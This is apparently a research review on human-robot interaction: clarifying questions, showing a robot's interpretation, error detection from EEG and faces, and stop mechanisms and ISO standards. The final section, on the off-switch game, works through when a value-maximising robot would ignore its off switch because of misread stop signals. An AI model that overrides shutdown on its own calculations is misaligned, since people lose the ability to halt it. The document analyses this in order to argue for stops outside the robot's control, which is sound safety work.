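The percentages are the share of tasks that passed every test. Asking closed more than half the gap, but the agents still missed some requirements and misunderstood others. Across the nine models in the study, agents misstated 3 to 6 percent of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67 percent of the tasks when it could ask.

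These agents were told to clarify important details, so the results don't show whether they would have noticed the gaps on their own. *ClarEval* (2026), another test of coding agents, also tells them to ask when a task is ambiguous or incomplete. Someone who gives an agent a vague request may not think to add such an instruction.

Agents seem less reliable when they decide for themselves whether to ask. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that methods relying on the model's own judgment often miss necessary questions. ClarifyGPT instead has the model write several programs and asks a question if they behave differently, but many of its questions are unnecessary. Special training helps. In one test, an agent described in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question for 85.6 percent of vague instructions, and correctly judged whether a question was needed for about 84 percent of all instructions, vague and complete.

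In most of this evidence, a missed question counts as an ordinary failure. For an agent that can delete files or send payments, a missed question may do much more harm, so its rule should include the penalty H too.

### The cost of too many questions

If people nearly always answer "yes" to a robot's questions, they may stop paying attention to them. Their answers would then become less reliable, and the robot depends on those answers most when a mistake would be dangerous. Frequent questions can also overwhelm the people who answer them, as Waymo's remote staff found during the power cut.

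An assistant that chooses its questions by their value can ask far fewer of them. On a household planning task, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant satisfied people's preferences 13 to 15 percent better than one trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked a fifth as many. When people could easily correct the assistant after it acted, asking wasn't always worthwhile.

In the bottle case, the robot would be wrong 43 percent of the time if it acted on its best guess. If swapping the bottle takes 30 seconds, corrections would add an average of 13 seconds, so asking a ten-second question is slightly better. If the person can redirect the arm in five seconds, corrections would add only about two seconds on average, and the robot should reach for the likelier bottle. Acting first works only if the person is watching and a wrong start is harmless.

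A robot can also space out its questions. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) sets a high penalty for interrupting someone just after a question, then lowers it steadily to a minimum. On its own, this penalty could stop the robot from asking an important question because it had just asked a trivial one. Including the harm H prevents that. Suppose the penalty temporarily rises to 3 successes. A robot with a 5 percent doubt about a drink will stay quiet, but with the same doubt about a medicine and H at 1,000, it will still ask, because the question is worth 50.

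## Letting the person see and correct the robot's reading

A robot that decides not to ask may still have misread the command, and the person can correct it only after noticing the mistake. The robot can help by showing how it understood the command, either before it moves or through the way it moves. Researchers have also tried having robots detect their own mistakes from signs of surprise in people's brain activity or on their faces.

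### Saying it aloud or listing the options

The simplest method is for the robot to repeat the command with the details it filled in, for example "I'll bring the glass in front of the mug." Repeating the person's own words, as in "You said 'bring me that'", only confirms that it heard them correctly. At 150 words a minute, the fuller sentence takes between three and four seconds. If the person needs another second to reply and gives 40 commands a day, confirmation takes about three minutes a day. People can hear the robot while looking elsewhere, but they may miss what it says over a running tap, and speech is a clumsy way to tell two identical glasses apart.

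People notice this drawback, but they seem more willing to accept it when a mistake would matter more, as in the experiment with the prop injection.

A robot can instead display the words it recognised. But *Should robots display what they hear?* points out that what researchers count as a technical error may seem entirely appropriate to the people talking to the robot. If the robot hears "bring me a red cup" instead of "the red cup", and there is only one red cup, showing the mistake distracts the person. It makes more sense to display the details that affect what the robot will do.

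A list of candidates, like IntenBot's nine suggestions, can include the right answer even when the robot's first guess is wrong. But it takes longer to read than a single sentence, and the person has to match each description to an object in the room.

### Marking the candidates in augmented reality

Augmented reality (AR) glasses can mark the objects directly by overlaying graphics on the wearer's view. In *Uncertain Pointer*, Tsai, Tacconi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 220 ways of marking objects from 120 papers and derived 25 designs. The mark can be beside the object, on it, around its outline or covering its whole surface. Some designs mark only the system's best guess. Others give each candidate its own colour or label, so the person can say "the pink one". A third group uses size, colour, opacity or a percentage to show how likely each candidate is.

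In the first of two online experiments, 60 people watched videos that imitated the view through AR glasses. They counted the marked objects and rated the designs. For a single object, they liked an outline best. Filling the object with colour hid its details and was unpopular. When there were several candidates, they preferred different colours over text labels, but they counted fastest when all the marks were the same colour.

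In the second experiment, 40 other people picked out the most and least likely candidates. Percentages and differences in size were the easiest to read but blocked more of the view than opacity, which blocked the least and was the hardest to read. The outline did badly here, probably because a thin line leaves little room for visible differences.

The choice of design affected how well people found the least likely candidate and how accurately they counted the candidates, but it had no significant effect on how well they found the most likely one. This matters when the robot's first guess is wrong, because the object the person wants then has one of the less prominent marks. If they overlook that mark, the display doesn't help them correct the robot.

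The experiments measured how well people read the marks, not how often they would catch a mistake, because the participants weren't trying to select anything. Tsai and colleagues suggest uses with robots but didn't test them. In one, someone asks a robot to put a plant "beside the pot", and the glasses outline and label several possible places. In another, the largest mark is on the wrong drawer, and the user shifts their gaze to correct it.

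Percentages would be misleading with a system like MIGU, whose belief values aren't calibrated. Showing only the order of the candidates would be more honest.

AR doesn't always help people anticipate what a robot will do, which they need to do to stop a mistake in time. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) compared AR with a mobile interface in a study of 30 people. Thirteen of the 15 people using AR correctly answered a question about where the robot was, compared with seven of the 15 using the mobile interface. But AR didn't reliably help people understand what the robot was doing or predict what it would do next. In an earlier experiment, however, described in *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025), people worked more accurately and faster when a headset showed the robot's planned movements than when they used a conventional two-dimensional display.

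### Moving so that the goal is clear early

A robot without a screen can show its interpretation through its movement. According to *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026), Dragan and colleagues were the first to distinguish predictable from legible motion. Predictable motion is what an observer who knows the goal would expect, usually the most direct path. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it early.

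Suppose two cups stand 20 centimetres apart, and a robot's hand starts 60 centimetres in front of the point midway between them. If the hand heads straight for the left cup, it is only 2.5 centimetres left of the middle after a quarter of the way. If it instead moves the full 10 centimetres left during that first quarter and then goes straight ahead, its goal is much clearer, and the path is only about 2 centimetres longer.

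Dragan and colleagues used Bayes' rule to model how an observer updates the probability of each goal as the hand moves. In a simple version, a goal becomes less plausible the more distance the robot would have wasted if it were heading there. If every wasted centimetre makes a goal 40 percent less plausible, an observer would be 63 percent sure of the left cup after the first quarter of the direct path, and 90 percent sure after the swing to the left.

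People seem to like legible motion. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) reports that participants in a study by Dragan and colleagues significantly preferred it to the most efficient path and to motion that merely avoided obstacles. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) tested it on a robot whose users share control with software that guesses their goal. Legible motion cut the users' effort by 27 percent, because they could see that the robot had guessed correctly and let it take over sooner. However, the task took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9.

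Stopping a wrong movement is harder, because the person may not have enough time. At 30 centimetres a second, the hand in the example would reach the cup 1.5 seconds after completing its swing. Going by the stopping times measured with the OpenZilo ring, someone who reacted as soon as the goal was clear could often stop the hand in time with a gesture (1.24 seconds), but would usually be too late with speech (2.18 seconds). A one-second pause before the hand closes would help, as would moving more slowly.

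Legible motion doesn't interrupt anyone, but it helps only people who are watching. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) reports that distraction changes how legible motion affects people who meet a robot in a hallway. A cook who is looking at the stove won't see the arm swing toward the wrong cup, so the robot may also need to say what it is doing.

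### Using brain signals alone

When people notice a mistake, even someone else's, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response called an error-related potential, usually within half a second. Electroencephalography (EEG) can record this response through electrodes in a cap. If a robot could detect it reliably, people could correct the robot without saying or doing anything.

In 2017, Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Boston University tested whether a robot could use a person's brain signals to correct its mistakes (*Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*). A participant wearing a cap with 48 electrodes sat half a metre from a Baxter robot that could reach for one of two targets. A light showed the participant which target was correct. The robot chose at random, with a 70 percent chance of being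 right, and moved its arm sideways to show its choice. A computer then analysed 0.8 seconds of the participant's brain activity. If it detected an error response, the arm switched to the other target.

Seven of the 12 participants only watched the robot, which was right half the time in most of their sessions. The other five controlled it with their brain signals, though the researchers excluded one of them because he was in a meditative state. Participants had no training for the task. For those who controlled the robot, the software learned to recognise each person's response from their first 50 trials.

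The table gives accuracy from a later analysis, which could use all the data from each session. Live performance was lower. Chance is the accuracy after randomly shuffling the labels.

| Brain response | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| To the robot's choice, when the person controlled it | 64% | 56% |
| To the robot's choice, when the person only watched | 65% | 59% |
| To the robot misreading the correction, all cases | 74% | 58% |
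| Same, when the robot's first choice was right | 87% | 58% |
| Same, when the robot's first choice was wrong | 83% | 73% |

Because there are only two targets, the robot reaches the correct one whenever the software classifies the person's brain signal correctly. The software's 64 percent accuracy is therefore worse than the 70 percent the robot would have achieved by ignoring the person. This is partly because the researchers set the software to miss fewer errors and accept more false alarms, since a missed error could injure someone in a dangerous task. But in this task, a false alarm sends the arm to the wrong target.

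When the robot misread a correction, the participant's brain produced a second response, about twice as strong as the first and less varied in shape from person to person. This makes it more promising, but the researchers analysed it only afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show how well a robot could use it live.

The task also suited brain signals unusually well. An error response indicates only that the choice was wrong, which is enough when there is one alternative. With eight equally likely goals, ruling out the robot's first choice would leave seven, and the person would still have to supply 2.8 bits of information to identify the right one.

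A switch under the arm also registered the start of the movement, so the computer could look for the response at exactly the right time. In a kitchen, nothing marks the moment when someone realises the robot is reaching for the wrong cup. *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (2026) explains that this moment isn't strictly tied to an outside event, so its researchers lined up the recordings of reported errors with the participants' button presses instead. That works for research, but someone who has pressed a button has already told the robot about the mistake.

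### Adding muscle signals to make the correction

The same group then used brain signals to detect an error and muscle signals to correct it. DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues published the full account in 2020 as *Plug-and-Play Supervisory Control Using Muscle and Brain Signals*. Seven untrained people supervised a Baxter robot as it moved a drill toward one of three targets on a mock aircraft fuselage. The software had learned only from other people's data, so participants could start without calibrating it.

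A light again showed the participant the correct target, and the robot chose the right one about 70 percent of the time. If the software detected an error response, the robot stopped and lit a second light at the target it had chosen. The participant then flicked their right hand left or right to move this second light from target to target, and electrodes on the forearm picked up the movement. After 3.5 seconds without another flick, the robot continued to the target they had selected. Participants could also interrupt the robot with a flick at any time, even if the software hadn't detected an error response.

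The robot's first choice was correct in 69.5 percent of trials, and its final choice in 97.3 percent. When it ended up at the wrong target, it was usually because the software had missed a gesture.

The muscle signals were much more reliable than the brain signals. When participants made single gestures on cue, the software gave exactly one correct reading in 92.8 percent of 345 trials. While they supervised the robot, it recognised 85 percent of the flicks to the right and 66 percent of those to the left. Most of the gestures it missed came in quick succession. Over about five hours, it also registered 17 gestures that nobody had made, or 3.4 an hour. These false activations would be a nuisance in a kitchen, but they would only interrupt the robot and let the person choose again.

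The brain-signal software was only about 54 percent accurate during the live experiment. It would have done better by never reporting an error, since the robot was right about 70 percent of the time. The gestures and the lamp must therefore account for most of the improvement, though the experiment had no gesture-only version to confirm this. Brain signals didn't obviously save time either. Compared with trials that needed no correction, those in which the software detected an error and the person then gestured took 8.2 seconds longer, and those in which the person interrupted with a gesture alone took 5.6 seconds longer.

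Correction was easy with only three targets because the person never had to move the light more than two places. With a list of nine, they might need eight flicks. The software took about 1.1 seconds to recognise each flick and often missed rapid ones, so pointing at the right target or naming it would probably be faster.

### Brain signals since 2020

Detection of error-related potentials has improved in some experiments. But Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026), in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, found only 13 suitable studies for their review, and in most of them the researchers had made the robot misbehave on purpose. Average accuracy was between 54 and 87.2 percent.

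Other researchers use the signals to train robots. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) describes a simulated arm trained to move a can past obstacles. The arm received a higher reward when software judged a brain recording less likely to contain an error response. Late in training, it succeeded 39 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent with detailed hand-designed rewards and zero when the only feedback was a reward for finishing and a penalty for collisions. The recordings came from 12 people who had watched a real robot in an earlier study, so nobody was reacting to the simulated arm. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) also reports faster learning on an arm with seven joints.

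Training tolerates a noisy signal better than correction does. Many of the errors in reading the signal cancel out over thousands of movements, but a person who wants to stop the robot from taking the wrong bottle needs it to read the signal correctly that time.

A noisy signal can still be useful if the person can easily cancel a wrong reading. *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (2026) describes a system that reads imagined movements as commands. Its software was 70 percent accurate on recorded data and 86 percent in live use. The improvement came partly from combining successive predictions and partly from letting users look away to cancel a wrong one.

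### Why faces reveal so little

Cameras are more practical than electrode caps, but a person's face may show nothing when something has gone wrong. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, June 2025) reports on 240 conversations between 40 people and Furhat, a robot with a projected face. The robot explained recipes and deliberately made four kinds of mistake: interrupting, giving too much information, giving too little, and saying something irrelevant. After replying to each remark, participants pressed a button to say whether they thought the robot had made a mistake.

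The study's main strength is that participants used buttons to mark mistakes themselves, whereas earlier researchers had usually relied on outside observers or assumed that people noticed every planned mistake. The conversations produced 2,600 video clips, and participants marked a mistake in 27 percent of them.

The researchers trained several models to use facial movements to pick out the clips with mistakes. They scored the models by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for guessing. The best model scored 0.48. The same method scored 0.78 on short internet clips of people who were obviously confused, so it could recognise confusion when people showed it clearly.

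People did no better. Seventeen observers watched 20 of the conversation clips without sound. Six of the clips contained a mistake. The observers classified 56 percent of the clips correctly, although answering "no mistake" every time would have scored 70 percent. On average they caught half of the mistakes, and they agreed with each other no more than chance would produce.

Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often notice a mistake without showing the robot that they have. They may not intend to give feedback, and the signs they give can be brief and subtle. The experiment may also have discouraged facial expressions. Participants probably expected mistakes, the mistakes had no consequences for them, and the robot never reacted to their expressions. Pressing a button may also have replaced frowning. The observers had no sound, so people's words or tone of voice might have revealed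 more.

### Reactions to a coffee robot

Physical mistakes provoke more visible reactions. For *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 49 people using it. The robot made 43 errors, some planned and some not, such as dropping a coffee capsule or omitting the cup, and people reacted to all but one.

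The reactions would have been hard for a robot to use. They began 18.8 seconds after the error on average, though the times varied widely and a few long delays may have raised the average. Many of the reactions were also just as common when nothing had gone wrong.

| Behavior | Share of errors that drew it | Share of interactions with it outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Talking | 49% | 54% |
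| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Helping the robot by hand | 44% | 0% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |

The two columns count different things, so they can be compared only roughly. Still, a grimace or a helping hand is good evidence of an error, while a smile is almost no evidence of one. The clear signs each followed fewer than half of the errors, so a robot can't assume there was no error just because it doesn't see one of them.

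Groups volunteered information about 96 percent of the errors they saw, while people on their own did so for 15 percent. A robot that assists one person at home would therefore get much less of this information.

A misread command may be even harder to spot than a dropped capsule. The robot can fetch the wrong bottle smoothly, and the person won't notice the mistake unless they check which bottle it is.

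### The ERR@HRI 3.0 challenge

*ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect errors from people's faces. The organisers supplied raw webcam video from two sets of recordings. In the first, 45 people watched 40 videos of robots or humans failing at something and six videos without a failure. Software had to tell which kind of video it was from the viewer's face. In the second, 29 people watched actions that stopped before the outcome and predicted whether each one would end well. Software had to work out the prediction from the viewer's face. An optional third task tested whether a model trained on one set would work on the other.

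The organisers tested their baseline models on people who weren't in the training data. On the first task, the model scored 0.502 on macro F1, which gives equal weight to detecting failures and detecting normal videos. This was only slightly better than chance. The model predicted "failure" for most clips, which is usually correct because 87 percent of them show one. On the second task, the model had an AUC of 0.564. Three teams submitted valid models, and each beat a baseline on at least one task.

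A robot may detect its own errors better if it has learned how a particular person's face reacts. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) used a camera worn on the neck to record facial movements from below the chin. Their model detected robot errors better than standard methods, and it worked particularly well on people in its training data. A home robot could learn its owner's reactions this way, but it would have much less data on a visitor's.

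### Silence is weak evidence of consent

Some robots announce a plan and go ahead unless someone objects. This treats silence as consent, but the results from Furhat show that silence can be poor evidence that nothing is wrong. Observers thought they saw a problem in 50 percent of the clips with a mistake and 41 percent of those without one. If 27 percent of exchanges contain a mistake, the chance of a mistake is still about 24 percent when an observer sees no sign of one.

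An announcement should work better than that, because it invites people to object. How much better depends on how many misreadings they catch. If a robot misreads one request in 20, people would have to catch 71 percent of the misreadings to meet the earlier limit of one wrong drink in 70. For medicines, where the limit is one error in 730,000, they could miss only one misreading in 36,500, and no one is that attentive.

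Silence can also mean that the person didn't hear, has left the room or can't speak. A robot can reasonably go ahead after silence if the person can easily undo the result, but before doing anything dangerous, it should wait for a clear answer and do nothing if none comes. If the person frowns or gasps, the robot should pause to check whether they object. The reaction may be a false alarm, but pausing usually does little harm.

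### When "yes" becomes a habit

Requiring a "yes" solves the problem only if the person considers the question. Suppose a robot asks for confirmation 20 times a day and is right 99 percent of the time. The person will see a wrong proposal about once every five days, after about 99 correct ones, and could easily start approving proposals without looking. More accurate software makes this habit harder to avoid because mistakes become rarer.

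A habitual "yes" carries little information. In the earlier left-bottle example, a "yes" from a careful person raised the robot's confidence from 95 to 99.7 percent. If the person approves 80 percent of the robot's mistakes out of habit, a "yes" raises it only to 96 percent. The robot receives the same word in both cases, so a program that assumes careful answers will be far too confident when the person approves out of habit.

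The coffee robot provides some evidence that people pay less attention to a robot over time. Of the seven people who came back, three became less engaged, for example walking away or looking at their phones, and five stopped filming the robot. But people also disengaged after repeated errors, so someone who looks away may either trust the robot too much or have given up on it. Some participants seem to have overestimated what the robot could perceive. They tried to help it by hand, but it couldn't recognise their help, and some of that help caused further errors.

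A display can also encourage too much trust. A single bright outline around a bottle makes a 57 percent guess look as certain as a 99 percent one. When the decision is close, the robot should also show the second most likely object.

For dangerous commands, asking the person for a missing detail is safer than asking for approval, because a question like "Which medicine?" can't be answered with a reflexive "yes". If the robot offers a list, it should not preselect an item, and it should vary the order so that the person can't always press the same spot. Asking such questions only for dangerous commands also gives people less chance to form a habit of answering without thinking.

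Designers can measure how often people approve proposals without checking them by having the robot occasionally propose something wrong on purpose and recording whether the person objects. The robot must never act on these test proposals, even if the person approves them, and people should know that it makes them. By the 3/n rule, someone who catches 30 test proposals in a row could still be missing about 10 percent. That may be good enough for drinks, but for medicines the robot should also scan the label and compare it with the prescription, which works even when the person isn't paying attention.

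## Making sure the robot can be stopped

When a robot misreads a command and nobody corrects it in time, someone has to stop the robot. Most people would shout "stop" or hold up a hand. A shout works from across the room and when both hands are full, and a visitor doesn't need to know where the stop button is. But a running tap can drown out a shout, a cupboard door can hide a raised hand, and a person in trouble may be unable to give either signal.

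Adding more recognisers helps only so much if they all run on the same computer. If a robot misses 5 percent of spoken stops and 5 percent of raised hands, and the misses are independent, someone who does both at once fails to stop it one time in 400. The earlier severity table allows one failure in 12,000. A third recogniser that missed one signal in 30 would meet that limit if its misses were also independent, but all three would probably share a computer. That computer could freeze, which may be why the arm is still moving in the first place. If it freezes in one emergency out of 1,000, the failure rate can't fall below 1 in 1,000, however many recognisers it runs.

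A stop that works without the computer avoids this problem. In *Athena*, Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) describe a tracked rescue robot with wired buttons on its arm that cut power to the motors even if the microcontroller has failed. The operator can also carry a wireless stop button, which costs less than 90 euros to build and sends its state over three radio links several times a second. If the robot receives nothing on any link for 300 milliseconds, it cuts motor power, so a flat battery in the button stops the robot. By contrast, if a speech recogniser's microphone breaks, it registers no command and the robot keeps going.

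### Protective and emergency stops

A safeguard usually triggers a protective stop when it detects a problem, such as someone stepping through a light curtain (a row of light beams across an opening). A person triggers an emergency stop when something has gone wrong or is about to.

| | Protective stop | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| Usual trigger | A safeguard such as a light curtain | A person pressing a button |
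| What it halts | The dangerous functions that the safeguard covers | All dangerous functions |
| Motor power afterwards | Can stay on | Off, either at once or after a controlled halt |
| Default performance level for industrial robots | d | c |
| Restart | Manual or automatic, for example once the person has left the monitored area | A deliberate reset, then a separate start command |

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) sets the rules for emergency stops. A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop at any time and in every operating mode. The stop overrides the machine's other functions, but must not impair protective ones such as releasing a trapped person. It lasts until someone deliberately disengages the device, and this reset must not start the machine. The design must let people press the button without first thinking about what will happen.

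ISO defines an emergency stop device as "manually actuated", so a spoken command doesn't qualify, even if a developer calls it an emergency stop. An emergency stop also can't replace other safeguards, such as a factory's light curtain.

ISO published a new two-part standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. The contents of the first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), list emergency, protective and normal stops separately. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of ISO's robotics committee, explains that the normal stop is for times such as the end of a shift, and is partly meant to keep people from misusing the emergency stop. It also gives the default performance levels in the table. Level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and level c less than three. The protective stop presumably has the stricter default because people rely on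 it every time they walk up to the robot.

Designers can depart from the defaults if they carry out a more thorough risk assessment. IBF Solutions describes the annex containing the defaults as informative, but ISO (2025) lists it as normative, meaning it is part of the requirements. Since September 7, 2026, robots that follow the standard have been presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the European Union's machinery directive.

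Manufacturers can do better than the defaults. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* gives failure rates for the company's robots equivalent to one dangerous failure in about 35 million hours for the emergency stop and one in about 2.6 million hours for the protective stop. None of the speech and gesture recognisers described so far comes with such a figure.

The two stops should also be independent. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics*, a company safety guide, requires every robot system to have a protective stop and "an independent emergency stop function". If both relied on the same controller and it failed, neither the light curtain nor the emergency stop button would stop the robot.

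A third standard, IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical equipment of machines and sorts stops into categories. Category 0 cuts power immediately. Category 1 uses power to bring the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts it, while category 2 leaves the power on after the halt. The previous edition of ISO 13850 allowed only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, according to iTeh's summary, *Safety of machinery*. In July, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2026) was still selling the 2016 edition of IEC 60204-1, amended in 2021. A new edition is in preparation, according to *IEC 60204-1 ED7*, a page from the Serbian standards institute (ISS).

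ISO 10218 doesn't cover most of the robots in people's homes. It applies to workplaces that exclude the public, and leaves out consumer, healthcare and service robots. ISO 13850 applies to machines in general, except handheld ones and those where an emergency stop wouldn't reduce the risk.

### How far the robot travels before it stops

A robot keeps moving while its software works out that someone wants it to stop, and then it needs some distance to brake:

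stopping distance = speed × recognition delay + braking distance

A robot moving at 1 metre per second that waits one second to confirm a gesture travels 1 metre before it starts to brake. If it then brakes steadily, its braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. At a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, it needs another 25 centimetres to stop.

The table shows how far a robot travels during the delay alone, at 1 metre per second and at 0.25 metres per second, the highest speed ISO 10218 allows in a robot's reduced-speed setting.

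| Way of stopping | Delay | At 0.25 m/s | At 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athena's wireless button, average with a clear line of sight | 0.008 s | 0.2 cm | 0.8 cm |
| Athena's wireless button, slowest result | 0.268 s | 7 cm | 27 cm |
| Gesture that the robot confirms for one second | 1 s | 25 cm | 1 m |
| Spoken "stop" to a robot arm, average | 1.41 s | 35 cm | 1.4 m |

Fabian and colleagues tested the wireless button 1,000 times in each of five settings. They timed how quickly releasing the stop restored motor power, because leftover voltage would have made the power cut harder to time precisely. Someone who presses the button at the moment all three links drop out may have to wait the full 300 milliseconds. At its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, Athena would travel 45 centimetres in that time. The 1.41 seconds for speech may also include some of the braking, since it was measured on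 a moving arm.

Under ISO 10218, a safety function can limit a robot's stopping time and stopping distance, and an annex explains how to measure them. The average stopping time isn't enough to set a safe distance. If a robot usually stops in half a second but occasionally takes two, people have to stay far enough away for a two-second stop.

The person may be moving too. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses another ISO formula to calculate how far a light curtain must be from a humanoid. The formula multiplies the total stopping time by 1.6 metres per second, the standard's speed for a walking person, and adds an allowance for how far someone can reach through the beams. The paper puts the worst stopping time at about 1.1 seconds, which gives a distance of nearly 1.8 metres before the allowance, in a work cell that measures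 only 3 by 1.5 metres.

Their total seems to assume that the wireless stop message takes no more than 39 milliseconds. The system allows up to 192 milliseconds for the message before the robot halts on its own. With that figure, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds and the distance is about 2 metres, or more if the robot is walking toward the person.

Slowing the robot down is the easiest way to shorten all these distances. Halving the speed halves the distance covered during the delay and cuts the braking distance to a quarter.

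### An arm that stops at "STOP" and resumes at "OKAY"

In *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025), Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues describe a robot arm they built that takes spoken instructions. The arm acts on a sentence only if the speaker ends it with "execute". Saying "STOP" bypasses the planning language model and halts the arm, which resumes when someone says "OKAY".

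Three people tried 30 commands (the results table lists 29). The recogniser caught every "stop" and "okay", but each person apparently said each word only once. For each word, three successes in three tries are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63 percent. The commands go to an online transcription service, so a lost internet connection could disable the spoken stop.

Sangchai and colleagues call the spoken stop command an emergency stop, and conclude from its delay of less than 1.5 seconds that such a robot can work without compromising hardware safety. The figure doesn't support that conclusion, because whether the delay is short enough depends on the arm's speed and how close the person is. The command also works only if the microphone, network and speech recogniser all do.

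The release word, "okay", is a bigger problem. When a robot arm hits someone, a colleague is likely to ask first, "Are you okay?" That could restart the arm while the injured person's hand is still under it. People also say "okay" to acknowledge what they hear, change the subject or fill a pause. If people around a robot say it ten times an hour at random moments, the chance that someone says it during the three minutes it takes to clear a jam is 39 percent.

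"OKAY" also both cancels the stop and sets the arm moving, which ISO 13850 treats as separate steps. When they are separate, an accidental reset does not by itself start the arm. The humanoid's work cell separates them too. After any stop, the operator has to clear the light curtain or release the emergency button, and then acknowledge the stop on a control panel before the robot can move.

A good stop word is something people shout without thinking, even if it sometimes halts the robot when someone says "let's stop for lunch". A release phrase, by contrast, should be something nobody says by chance, such as "release the robot arm", and a dangerous robot should also require a button press. Anyone may say "stop", but designers have to limit who may give the release.

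### A person with a hand on the button

An emergency stop button works only if someone presses it. *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) describes five three-day workshops in which professional dancers improvised with robot arms. One dancer moved one arm by hand while a second arm copied its movements beside another dancer. Each arm had an emergency stop button and a team member assigned to keep watch and press it if necessary.

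In February 2024, the team was testing a recorded movement before a dance and replayed it on the wrong robot. The two robot arms looked identical, but this one had less free space around it. A dancer was leaning back on cushions nearby with her prostheses off. When the robot moved unexpectedly, she drew in her arms and glanced at the button operator, and the man at the software controls made a concerned noise and stood up. The robot then swung quickly toward her legs. When it was close to her left thigh, the button operator pressed the button and the robot froze.

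Nobody spoke in the roughly ten seconds between the first signs of unease and the press, so a robot that stopped only for speech would have kept going.

On another occasion that day, a dancer turned her back on the moving arm and crouched beneath it, and the arm brushed her back. The operator tensed, with her hand over the button, but didn't press it because she decided that the dancer was taking the risk on purpose. The dancer later called it one of her nicest moments with the robot. From where the operator sat, it could be hard to tell a skilled performance from an impending accident.

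The operator also worried about spoiling a dancer's fun by stopping the robot for no reason. She recalled thinking, "my God, I haven't pressed it properly," after the press that did stop it. Benford and colleagues suggest that operators practise with the button in advance. MammoBot's designers recommend confirming every stop request with a clear light or sound, which would show operators that the press had worked. Teams can reduce the social pressure by agreeing beforehand that nobody has to justify a stop.

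The cushions were meant to make the session safer, but they may have made it harder for the dancer to get away. Like most of the evidence from these workshops, this comes from one incident and the recollections of the people involved, but it shows that a trained observer with a working stop button can still hesitate.

### The off-switch game

In the cases described so far, the robot obeys any stop signal it recognises, but a robot that chooses its actions by their expected value might not. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) uses game theory to analyse when such a robot has a reason to let people switch it off.

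A robot whose only aim is to do what a person values is considering an action, but it isn't sure how much the person would value it. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or defer by announcing its plan and letting the person decide whether to switch it off. If the person knows whether the action is good and always decides correctly, only good actions go ahead. Deferring is then never worse than the other two choices, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The robot keeps the off switch working so that it can benefit from the person's knowledge of whether the action is good.

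If a robot's action is worth +1 with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2, acting without asking has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Deferring to a person who is always right has an expected value of 0.8, because the person blocks every bad action.

In the paper, noise comes from people who sometimes make the wrong choice, but misread signals have the same effect. If the robot misreads the person's decision with probability e, it loses some good actions and carries out some bad ones. Deferring is then worth 0.8(1 − e) − 0.4e, or 0.8 − 1.2e. When e is one third, this falls to 0.4, the value of acting without deferring. If the error rate is higher, a robot that only maximises value does better, by its own calculation, if it stops deferring.

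When a robot that misreads 40 percent of signals registers "stop", there is a 73 percent chance that the action was good and the person actually said to go ahead. Continuing is then worth about 0.18 on average and stopping is worth 0, so the robot continues.

The robot acts without deferring when the misreading rate is above a limit, which depends on how sure the robot is and how much harm it expects from a mistake. The table shows this limit. H is again the harm of a bad action, measured in successes.

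| Robot's confidence that the action is good | H = 2 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | Never |
| 99% | 2% | Never |
| 99.9% | 0.2% | 9% |

For current recognisers, a misreading rate of one third would be poor and 2 percent would be good. The robot in the OpenZilo tests failed to carry out the right action in about a tenth of trials. At that failure rate, a robot that was 99 percent confident and expected only mild harm would ignore its off switch.

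### Why the stop should be outside the robot's calculations

Designers could respond to this result by giving injuries their proper weight. With H at 100, the robot never acts on its own unless it is more than 99 percent sure. They could also make the stop signal clearer, since even a confident robot has little reason to ignore a button that almost never gives a false reading.

Both replies assume that the robot's estimates are right. A robot might be 99 percent sure that its actions are good when only 80 percent of them are. If H is 2 and 5 percent of signals are misread, it will act without deferring. Acting is really worth 0.4, while deferring would have been worth 0.74. The stop has to work when the robot's calculation is wrong in this way, which is especially likely after it has misread a command, because it is then confident about the wrong thing.

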